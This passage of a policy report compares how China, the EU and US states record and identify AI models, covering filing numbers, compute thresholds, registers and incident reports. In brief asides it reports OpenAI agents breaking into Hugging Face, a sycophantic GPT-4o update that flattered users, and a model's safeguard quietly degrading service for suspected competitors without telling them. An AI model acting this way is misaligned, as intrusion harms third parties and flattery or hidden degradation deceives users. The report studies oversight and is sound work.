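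The test results would not identify a model very well either. Each company writes its own questions and keeps changing them, and assessors draw from them at random, so a later inspector would probably use different questions. Scores also vary by chance. A model that gives acceptable answers to 91% of the questions in a very large bank would score below 90% on about one in eight random draws of 1,000, even if its weights had not changed. Two quite different models could also both score 95%. To recognise a model from the tests, an inspector would need the original questions and the model's answers to them. The company submits its questions, but Guangzhou's guide does not mention the answers.

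### Registering an application

Many AI products run on another company's model. A travel app, for example, might send its customers' questions to a large developer's model through an API. If the developer has already filed the model, the company behind the app only needs to register the app.

The local office of the CAC handles registration. In Guangzhou, the company submits much the same material as for service filing, including test accounts, but no safety assessment report. It receives an "online number" (上线编号) instead of a filing number. The guide describes one route for both procedures, through the province to the national CAC, but the CAC's own notices assign registration to the local offices, so practice may differ between provinces.

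A registered application depends on another company's filing. If the developer replaces the filed model with a new checkpoint, the application's answers may change even though its operator has changed nothing. Neither Guangzhou's guide nor the CAC's latest notice specifies whether the operator must then update its registration.

### The growth in numbers

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes running totals every few months. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024. Later totals appear in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026), *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) and two reports in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*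 (2026). The most recent total is in the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 (from MLex's figures) | Cui, MLex |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
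| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Registrations have grown faster than filings in recent months. Local offices registered 224 applications in September and October 2026, almost a quarter of all registrations on record. A growing share of the entries are therefore products that depend on another developer's model.

ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out that these totals do not show how many models China has developed or how many companies work in the field. They probably do not show how many services are still running either. Article 17 provides for cancelling a filing, yet each total since the end of 2024 equals the previous total plus the new entries. For example, the 1,112 services on file in August plus the 133 that followed make 1,245. Either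 nobody cancelled a filing in that time, or the CAC counts every filing ever completed. The notice suggests the latter, since it gives a cumulative number of completed filings.

### What a user can check with the number

Under the CAC's notice, a company whose generative AI application is already online must show which filed or registered service it uses. It has to display the model's name and its filing or online number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Users can look the number up in the CAC's published list, so they could spot a product that shows no number or an invented one.

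App stores make a similar check on a larger scale. In July 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the permits required in China. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) quotes the operator's explanation to the developers. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, including failure to file or register. By early July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所, which does not break the figure down by offence. Huawei's app store responded to the campaign with a dedicated check for filings. Hadfield would place a similar duty on buyers, but here the checking is done by a few large intermediaries that can afford it.

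The filing number does not show which model produced an answer. As with the certificate that McKernon and colleagues propose, a company could display a genuine number while sending requests to another model.

The names in the list are often too broad to show which model a service uses. The seven phone services from July 2026 include "Apple Intelligence" and "Samsung Galaxy AI", which are brands for whole sets of features. The law firm's digest also reports that several Samsung flagship phones would carry small models made by the Chinese company ModelBest, but Samsung's entry would be the same without them. In September the CAC added three more phone services, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) also lists these by product name.

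### What the regulator holds, and what happens after an update

The confidential file is much fuller than the public list. The table compares them for service filing, using the materials in Guangzhou's guide.

| Item | Public list | Regulator's file |
|---|---|---|
| Service name and filing number | Yes | Yes |
| Version or checkpoint | Only if the name contains one | Not mentioned |
| Hash of the weights | No | Not mentioned |
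| Description of the algorithm and training data | No | Yes |
| Safety assessment report | No | Yes |
| Test questions | No | Yes |
| Model's answers to the questions | No | Not mentioned |
| System prompt and sampling settings | No | Not mentioned |
| Blocked keywords | No | Yes |
| Working test accounts | No | Yes |

Items marked "not mentioned" may still be part of the filing. The guide lists the filing form but does not reproduce its fields, one of which could ask for a version name. The assessment report might contain sample answers. A hash seems less likely, since a company would need instructions on which files to hash and how. The guide does not specify whether test accounts stay open after launch. If they do, officials can keep testing the live service, but without a record of its earlier answers they would struggle to tell whether the model has changed. Bit Wise's sources described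 continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch, which may include informal notice of new versions.

The rules are vaguest about updates. Article 17 requires a company to amend its filing after changes but does not specify which changes count. If the filing describes the service in general terms, a developer could replace the model's weights and the filing would still be accurate. The national standard requires a company to repeat its in-house safety assessment after an "important" update but does not define "important". Assessors then look for a record of each assessment. The standard has no provision for sending these records to the CAC or for getting a new filing number.

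According to the CAC's notice, one filed service changed its filing information in September and October 2026. The notice does not explain what changed. There were 1,112 services on file at the start of September, and it is very unlikely that only one of them updated its model in those two months. Provincial offices may handle other amendments without announcing them, and some developers may file a new model under a new name instead of amending the old entry. Even so, the figure suggests that most updates do not appear in the public record.

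On phones, several versions of a model can be in use under one filing number at the same time. Under the standard, providers should send repeated reminders to users who have gone a long time without installing a major model update, which implies that some will still be running the old model. An inspector could at least examine the weights, which are stored on the phone, but the published entry contains nothing to compare them with.

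If a Chinese court needed to know which model answered a user on a given day, the CAC could supply the approved description and the questions from the original assessment, but these would only partly identify the model. The closest thing to a version history would be the company's own records of its reassessments, which would cover only the updates the company had considered important.

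## The EU database and the notification of general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act provides for two records. One is a public database of *high-risk AI systems*, products for sensitive uses such as hiring, school admissions or credit scoring. The other consists of the notifications that developers send to the European Commission about general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The public database has no field for the model inside a system, so the entry for a recruitment tool need not show whose model it runs on. In China, by contrast, an application must display the name and number of the filed model it uses.

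### The public database

Under the Act, the *provider* of a system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 49*, a provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market. This applies to systems for the uses listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, which go into national registers. A provider must also register a system with a listed use even if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. Public authorities separately register their use of high-risk systems.

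Under the Commission's text of *Article 71*, the Commission runs the database, and its contents must be public and machine-readable. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are shorter and go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

The Commission's text of *Annex VIII* lists what the provider of a high-risk system must enter and keep up to date:

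- names and contact details of the provider and any representative
- the system's trade name and "any additional unambiguous reference allowing the identification and traceability" of the system
- its intended purpose, with a short description of its inputs and operating logic
- its status, such as on the market, withdrawn or recalled
- the member states where it is available
- any certificate from an outside assessor, and the provider's own declaration that the system complies with the Act
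- instructions for use, except for police and migration systems

Only the trade name and the "unambiguous reference" identify the system. The annex has no field for a hash and does not define what the reference must distinguish. A version number would satisfy the requirement, and apparently so would a catalogue number that stays the same through ten years of updates. EU rules on medical devices give the manufacturer less discretion, since they require a code for each version or model.

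A public authority registers its use of an AI system by giving the web address of the provider's entry. If the provider later changes the description, the address leads to the new text, and the annex does not require the database to keep the old one.

### Notifying a general-purpose model

The second record depends on the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it.

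The second alternative can bring the notification forward by months. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that providers should estimate the total compute before a large training run starts, since companies allocate computing power in advance. A provider whose estimate exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission at that point. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute for as long as the model is in use, because later training counts too. A notification can therefore describe a model that does not exist yet. Even if the law required a hash of the weights, the provider could only add it later.

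The guidelines ask for very little in a notification:

- the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures (for example 2.3 × 10^25)
- a description of how the provider made the estimate

The provider presumably names the model as well, but the guidelines do not prescribe a version name or any other identifier. The compute figure is too coarse to serve as an identifier. If a developer used exactly 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and then retrained it with another 1%, the total would be 2.323 × 10^25, which still rounds to 2.3 × 10^25.

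A developer that disputes the classification, arguing that its model does not present systemic risks despite the compute used to train it, has to send more information. The Commission strongly advises it to include anything that bears on the model's capabilities, such as architecture, number of parameters and training techniques. The Commission may therefore receive the fullest descriptions of the models that developers consider least dangerous. If it accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially.

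The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 does not set a format, an identifier or a deadline for the first edition. A list of names would let buyers check whether the law treats a model as highly capable, but not which version they are using.

### The documents that developers keep

The developer of a general-purpose model keeps much more information in its technical documentation, which it must give to the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises these models) or to national authorities on request. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to cover the model's release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, training methods, data and compute. Developers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation results, their adversarial testing and a description of how they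 adapted the model, including by fine-tuning. The annex has no separate item for a version or a hash.

The Commission's text of *Annex XII* covers what the developer must give to companies that build the model into their own products. It starts with the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies and release date. The word "versions" appears in a passage that Prighter's *Annex XII* reproduces, but it refers to relevant software, not the model.

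The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, is more precise. In its transparency chapter (European Commission, *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025), signatories commit to drawing up model documentation and keeping it up to date. They can do this on a standard Model Documentation Form, where the developer enters the model's name and lists the publicly available versions that the document covers. If the model was made by modifying an earlier one, the developer also names that model and, if it had several versions, the version used.

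The form also has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, or the web address of the service if it does not. This is the only mention of a hash in the EU's records, and the developer supplies the evidence only "where available". Signing the Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Developers that don't sign must still meet the requirements of Annex XI, but can use their own format.

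Signatories with systemic-risk models also write a safety and security model report for the AI Office. The report describes the versions on the market or in internal use and how they differ in risks and safeguards. Signatories must revise it when changes undermine its conclusions. The report is closer to a version history than anything in China's published rules, although it distinguishes versions by description.

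| Record | When it is due | Who sees it | What could identify a version | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Before the system goes on the market | Everyone, except for police, migration and border systems | Trade name and a reference the provider chooses | No |
| Notification | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing the model will | The Commission (the public sees a list of models) | Nothing prescribed | No |
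| Annex XI documentation | When the model goes on the market, then kept current | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Release date and technical description | No |
| Model Documentation Form | As for Annex XI, for signatories | As for Annex XI, with some parts for companies that build on the model | List of public version names | Where available |
| Safety and security model report | When the model goes on the market, for signatories | AI Office | Description of each version | No |

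### One large training run, one model

A developer needs to know whether an update creates a new model, because a new model above the threshold would need its own notification and documents. The Commission admits that techniques such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs), quantisation and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. It therefore interprets "model" broadly in its guidelines.

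Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds its general capabilities. Any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models", whether it happens before or after the model goes on the market. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm note, interprets this strictly to mean that the original provider's later work on the run never creates a new model.

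This makes descent from the same training run a fourth sense of "same model", alongside identical weights, similar behaviour and a shared name. All the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI made from one pre-training run would count as one model, including the sycophantic update of April 2025 and the version that replaced it. A 4-bit copy made by OpenAI would also count as that model, as would a coding model fine-tuned from the same run and sold under another name. A newly pre-trained model would count as a new model even if the developer kept the old product name.

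Distilled models are harder to classify. A small model trained on a large one's answers may have had its own pre-training run, which would make it a separate model. Or the developer may have shrunk the large model directly, which looks more like further development.

The broad definition works well for assigning responsibility. Developers cannot shed their duties by renaming a model, and the Act requires them to assess systemic risk throughout the life cycle. If every update counted as a new model, OpenAI would have had to go through the procedure several times in a year for one product. But the training run a model came from is a poor identifier, because outsiders usually cannot see it. They would need the developer's internal records to match a service to a notification.

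The definition may also affect deadlines. According to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Sorbonne page that reproduces Commission material, models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's interpretation, a version released in 2026 from an older pre-training run would seem to share the 2027 deadline.

### When another company changes the model

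A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' test for this is whether the modification uses training compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

The Commission set the threshold as a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, so a fixed number of operations would cover light changes to large models and leave out heavy changes to small ones. When a company retrains all the weights, the number of parameters (N) stays the same, so by the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, it reaches a third of the original compute by using about a third as many training tokens as the original developer. For Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained on 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, that is over five trillion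 tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The substitute can be much stricter than the main rule, since a company modifying a model of Llama's size would become a provider after using a quarter of the compute the main rule allows. If a developer keeps its training compute secret, customers who modify its model can therefore become providers after using less compute.

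Whether further training creates a new model can depend on who does it. If a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends 2 × 10^25 on further reinforcement learning, it still has the same model. If an independent company did the same reinforcement learning, that training would use more than a third of the original compute, so the company would become the provider of a new model and have to notify the Commission of it. Its documentation duties would cover only the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it is less clear who made the change, because the customer chooses the data but the developer keeps the weights. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this.

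The main objection to the one-third test is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. In Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers report seeing fine-tuning on modest datasets quickly affect capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. Hadfield's example of the model fine-tuned on insecure code also suggests that the amount of training is a weak guide to its effect. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it primarily forward-looking. The test is also only an indicative criterion in guidelines that do not bind providers, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

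For now, most fine-tuned copies of open-weight models probably have no new provider under the Act and so need no notification of their own, even if they behave very differently from the original.

### The position in December 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it of a model, and it can designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative. It is not clear whether the Commission has published the list that Article 52 requires.

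The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. Only the 2027 date matters for the database, because Article 49 does not cover those products.

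The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The duty to register is in Section 5, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1, and until it applies, providers probably have nothing to register.

The Omnibus also shortened the entry for systems whose providers consider them not to be high-risk. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. The public will see which exception a provider relied on, but only national authorities will be able to ask for the assessment behind it. Article 49's rules for the non-public section still refer to one of the two deleted items, which looks like a drafting error.

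Older systems may stay out of the database for years. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. To decide whether a design has changed, an inspector would need to know what it was in 2027, but an unregistered system has no database entry to check.

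The database seems to be unfinished. In August 2026 the front page of the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* carried the label "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". The Commission writes there that providers must register, but given the label, the page is weak evidence that registration is possible yet.

### What an inspector could establish

In 2028, an inspector examining a recruitment tool built on another company's model could use the database to confirm who is responsible for the tool, what it is for and whether its provider has recalled it. If the provider used a version number as the tool's reference, she could compare it with the number the tool displays. She could not tell whether the provider had replaced the underlying model unless the description of the tool's operating logic named that model.

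She would also have to ask a different authority about the model. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus reduces this split by giving the AI Office sole authority over many systems whose developers belong to the same corporate group as the model's developer. But for a tool from an independent company, like this one, different authorities would still hold the two files.

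The main figure in the notification is the compute used to train the model, which would be of little use to an AI Office official trying to identify a hosted model. With a copy of the weights, she could count the parameters exactly, but she could not read the training compute from the file. The Annex XI documentation gives the parameter count, which she could use to detect that a developer had substituted a smaller model, but not to distinguish two checkpoints with the same architecture.

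The Code's documents would help more, especially with open-weight models. If a developer distributes its weights and has entered their hash in the form, the official can hash a copy and determine whether it matches. For GPT-4o, a hosted model, the form in April 2025 could have contained the web address of OpenAI's service instead, which would have confirmed only where the answers came from. The safety and security model report might have described both versions, but only OpenAI's own logs could have shown which one answered a given user.

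The Act allows the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, so the Commission could repeat the tests in the model report and compare the scores. Similar scores would be weak evidence that the model was the same, as with the Chinese pass rates. Running the service and the old checkpoint side by side on the same questions would be more reliable, but neither the notification nor the documentation rules appear to require developers to keep old checkpoints.

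## Registration and reporting in the United States

The first US register for frontier AI lists companies instead of models. New York opened it on 10 November 2026 under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Large frontier developers must register with the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. Developers provide information about their models in separate reports, which they either publish on their own websites or send to the state in confidence.

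### What New York registers

The Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that has itself used that much computing power on a model, or intends to. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company based elsewhere is covered if its model operates even partly in New York.

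In New York, a business that modifies a model would have to use the full 10^26 operations itself to count as a frontier developer. A business that downloads a frontier-scale open-weight model and fine-tunes it with little compute is therefore probably not one, however much it changes the model's behaviour. The EU's one-third test would at least cover heavy modifications.

A large developer registers by filing a disclosure statement. Its contents appear in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of state law that creates the register:

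- the company's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its main office and its New York offices
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone who holds 5% or more or did so in the past five years, and for a publicly traded one only those who hold 50% or more
- three contacts, the first of whom receives questions from DIGIT and other authorities

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of "the frontier model" passes to someone else. The ownership condition is odd because none of the listed items names a model. If a developer with five models sold one, an official could not tell from the old statement which one had been sold.

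DIGIT might be able to fill this gap, because the law also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". Read broadly, this would let the office add a list of models to its form, or even hashes of their weights. But the phrase could also be read to cover only further detail about the company, and a developer could argue that the legislature would have mentioned models if it had wanted them included. The Department of Financial Services also has broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

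No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This resembles Hadfield's proposal to make registration a condition of taking part in the market, but the penalty is small. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that its statement is missing or false. It can also recover any unpaid share of the office's costs, which large developers must cover. A full year of daily fines would total $365,000, or about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The section does not give DIGIT the power to suspend a model, which is the off-switch in Hadfield's proposal.

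New York's Attorney General can ask a court for much larger penalties, up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply when a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaches its own safety framework. A missing disclosure statement might count as a missing document, although the National Law Review's guide *New York RAISE Act* treats the two sets of penalties as distinct. When the portal opened, a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register, The Paypers reported. A week later the Attorney General announced a unit, which was still hiring, to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

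DIGIT must publish a list of the registered developers, without their contact details. Buyers will be able to use it to look up a company, but not to find out which model a product uses. For some purposes, regulating companies may be better than regulating models.

### Reports about models in New York and California

A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to the Act's text on the New York State Senate's website, the report must give the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

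The list of required items does not include the model's name. Developers will surely give one, partly because the Act lets them put this information in an ordinary model card. But the name does not have to distinguish one version from the next, and the release date is the only required item that comes close to identifying a version.

Whether an update needs a new report depends on whether it counts as a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide this, so each company writes its own test. One might use the amount of additional training, and another the change in dangerous capabilities. Under a test based on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o would probably not have needed a new report, since flattering users has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. The Attorney General can penalise a large developer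 for breaking its own test, but the Act sets no minimum standard for the test. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework, so they may not have a written test.

A developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full information for five years. That information could help an inspector who examines the model years later. However, the Act does not require the developer to keep the weights, so it might have deleted the model by then.

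California's frontier law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and has the same gap. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as identical. California does not register developers. Developers publish their own transparency reports and send confidential reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

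### Models used only inside the company

Neither state requires a transparency report for a model that its developer uses only internally. Large developers instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. According to the National Law Review's guide, New York's summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter.

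This schedule is slow compared with the time companies spend on a model before release. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). If a developer started using a similar model internally on 1 January and released it six weeks later, New York's deadline for the first summary would be 30 April. The state might first learn of the risks of internal use about eleven weeks after release.

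The summaries matter because some powerful models are never released to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). Under New York's rules, such a model would have no transparency report. If the break-in met the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it separately, within 72 hours in New York. New York's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to identify the model.

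| Record | Who holds it | What identifies the model |
|---|---|---|
| Registration (New York) | DIGIT, which publishes a list of companies | Nothing |
| Transparency report (New York and California) | The developer, on its website | Release date, and whatever name the developer uses |
| Internal-use summary (New York and California) | The state, in confidence | Nothing prescribed |
| Incident report (New York) | DIGIT, in confidence | Nothing prescribed, apart from whether internal use was involved |

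### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements are similar to California's but add independent audits of safety compliance.

An auditor could see records that outsiders cannot, such as the log of when each version went into use. To check whether a developer had published a report for every substantially modified version, the auditor would need a list of all versions, including those the developer considered too minor to report. An audit could therefore produce the version history that New York's and California's reports lack, but only if the auditor examined releases. An audit limited to written policies would not compare one model with another.

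Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an earlier version of the Act that required a yearly independent audit, whose report the developer would have had to keep for the life of the model plus five years. The final Act dropped the audit requirement. The state has instead founded the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. It starts with $55 million in donations and capital, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The state could learn more about how models behave from these evaluations than from the written reports, but the centre would have to record exactly what it tested.

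### The federal record

The federal government also briefly made reporting mandatory. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a company would have notified the bureau by email, then received a questionnaire and had 30 days to answer it. Commerce estimated that between zero and fifteen companies met the criteria.

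In its comment on the proposal, *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS warned that quarterly reports could miss rapid breakthroughs. It suggested letting the bureau request extra reports between quarters and giving employees and outsiders a voluntary way to report. The power to request extra reports would also help with the internal-use summaries in New York and California. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and the proposed rule never became final.

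Federal policy now relies on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to models before release and rules out mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, has agreements with five laboratories. Ten days after the order, Commerce used a different law to impose its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

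Access before release lets government testers work with the model itself, which the state reports do not. But a developer can keep training the model after the test, and a voluntary arrangement does not require it to submit the version it releases. Congress has not required this either, and by mid-October 2026 it had enacted none of the AI bills introduced that July.

### Joining the records

A developer with customers across the country may soon be sending overlapping reports to several states. Narayan proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to start because DIGIT is part of its financial regulator. The RAISE Act already lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and exempts the reports it passes on from New York's public-records law, so Narayan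 thinks New York could do this without new legislation. However, DIGIT would decide whether to share, and each receiving state would need its own way to keep the reports confidential.

Delaney and colleagues propose a single standard for reporting on internal use that would cover SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. This would save developers from writing three different reports and make the reports easier to compare.

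A shared platform or format does not guarantee that officials can match the reports. Suppose California receives a summary about an unreleased model in April, and New York receives one from the same company in July. If neither summary identifies the model, officials comparing them cannot tell whether they concern the same one. The company could solve much of this by giving each internal model a code name and using it in every report. The code name would reveal very little, though it would not prove which weights the company had assessed.

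Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT may also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. Developers that use the federal rule must send DIGIT copies of their federal reports. From 2028 DIGIT will publish a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will not be able to connect an incident to a product.

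### A single national standard or state laws

One argument for a national standard is cost. New York charges for its register, Illinois requires audits and California does neither, although all three laws are aimed at much the same few companies. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as in tension with the Trump administration's preference for one federal law over differing state laws. A federal office would also be better placed to issue one identifier for each model and to compare entries from every developer. Answering some of the most serious questions, such as whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, requires access to classified information, which state officials generally lack.

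Governor Hochul negotiated amendments to bring New York's law closer to California's, so a developer can probably use the same framework and transparency report in both states. The companies covered by these laws can also afford the paperwork. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

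In December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting de facto safety rules while Congress struggled to agree on federal ones. For identifying models, the best outcome would be a federal register that gave every version its own entry and shared it with the states. The worst would be a federal law that cancelled the state duties and relied on voluntary access, because developers would then no longer have to report on their frontier models to any state or the federal government.

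## What to register: weights, systems, deployments or developers

New York registers companies, China records services, and the EU takes notifications of models, which it defines by their training run. The designer of a new registry would have to choose what to register, and the main options are a model's weights, the AI system built around them, each deployment of that system, and the developer.

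The choice of what to register matters when a developer releases the same weights in more than one form. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of them, and at launch Anthropic limited it to a set of US organisations, according to tbreak.

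| Unit | What one entry covers | Question it answers | Entries for the September release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One checkpoint | What computed this output? | 1 |
| AI system | One product, with its filters, instructions and tools | What product did the user meet? | 2 by name, 4 if the claude.ai app and a security scanner count separately |
| Deployment | One system running in one place with one configuration | Where does it run? | At least 8 |
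| Developer | One company | Who is answerable? | 1, or 2 with the Irish company that acts as provider in Europe |

### One release, counted four ways

A registry entry for a model's weights would record what the model can do without safeguards. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. This is the relevant figure if someone steals the weights, because the classifiers that block dangerous requests are not part of the weights.

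A record of Fable's weights does not always identify the model that answers a request to Fable. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore publishes no cyber scores for Fable and considers its performance on such tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. An inspector who looked up Fable's weights to learn what had computed its answer to a question about hacking would probably find the wrong model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts such fallbacks, across all topics, at under 5% of sessions on average for those two models, the previous pair.

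If a registry listed systems, Fable and Mythos would each have their own record and scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, as TechSpot reported from Anthropic's figures. The system prompt also affects results. In a strictly graded test, Anthropic sent the model clearly harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt, 5.33% of its replies helped with the harm, compared with 0.47% under the near-final instructions for the claude.ai app. A registry with a single entry for the weights would have to choose one of these numbers or average them.

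Registering Fable and Mythos as separate systems would hide the connection between them. Someone who gets round Fable's safeguards may gain access to much of what Mythos can do, and a regulator could not tell this from two separate entries. A system can also change within days of its release. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a safeguard that made the model less useful to anyone it detected building a competing frontier AI. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, it did not notify the user. Two days after the launch, a changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair recorded a revised description of the safeguard, which now made the system fall back to an Opus model. The product name stayed the same, and presumably so did the weights.

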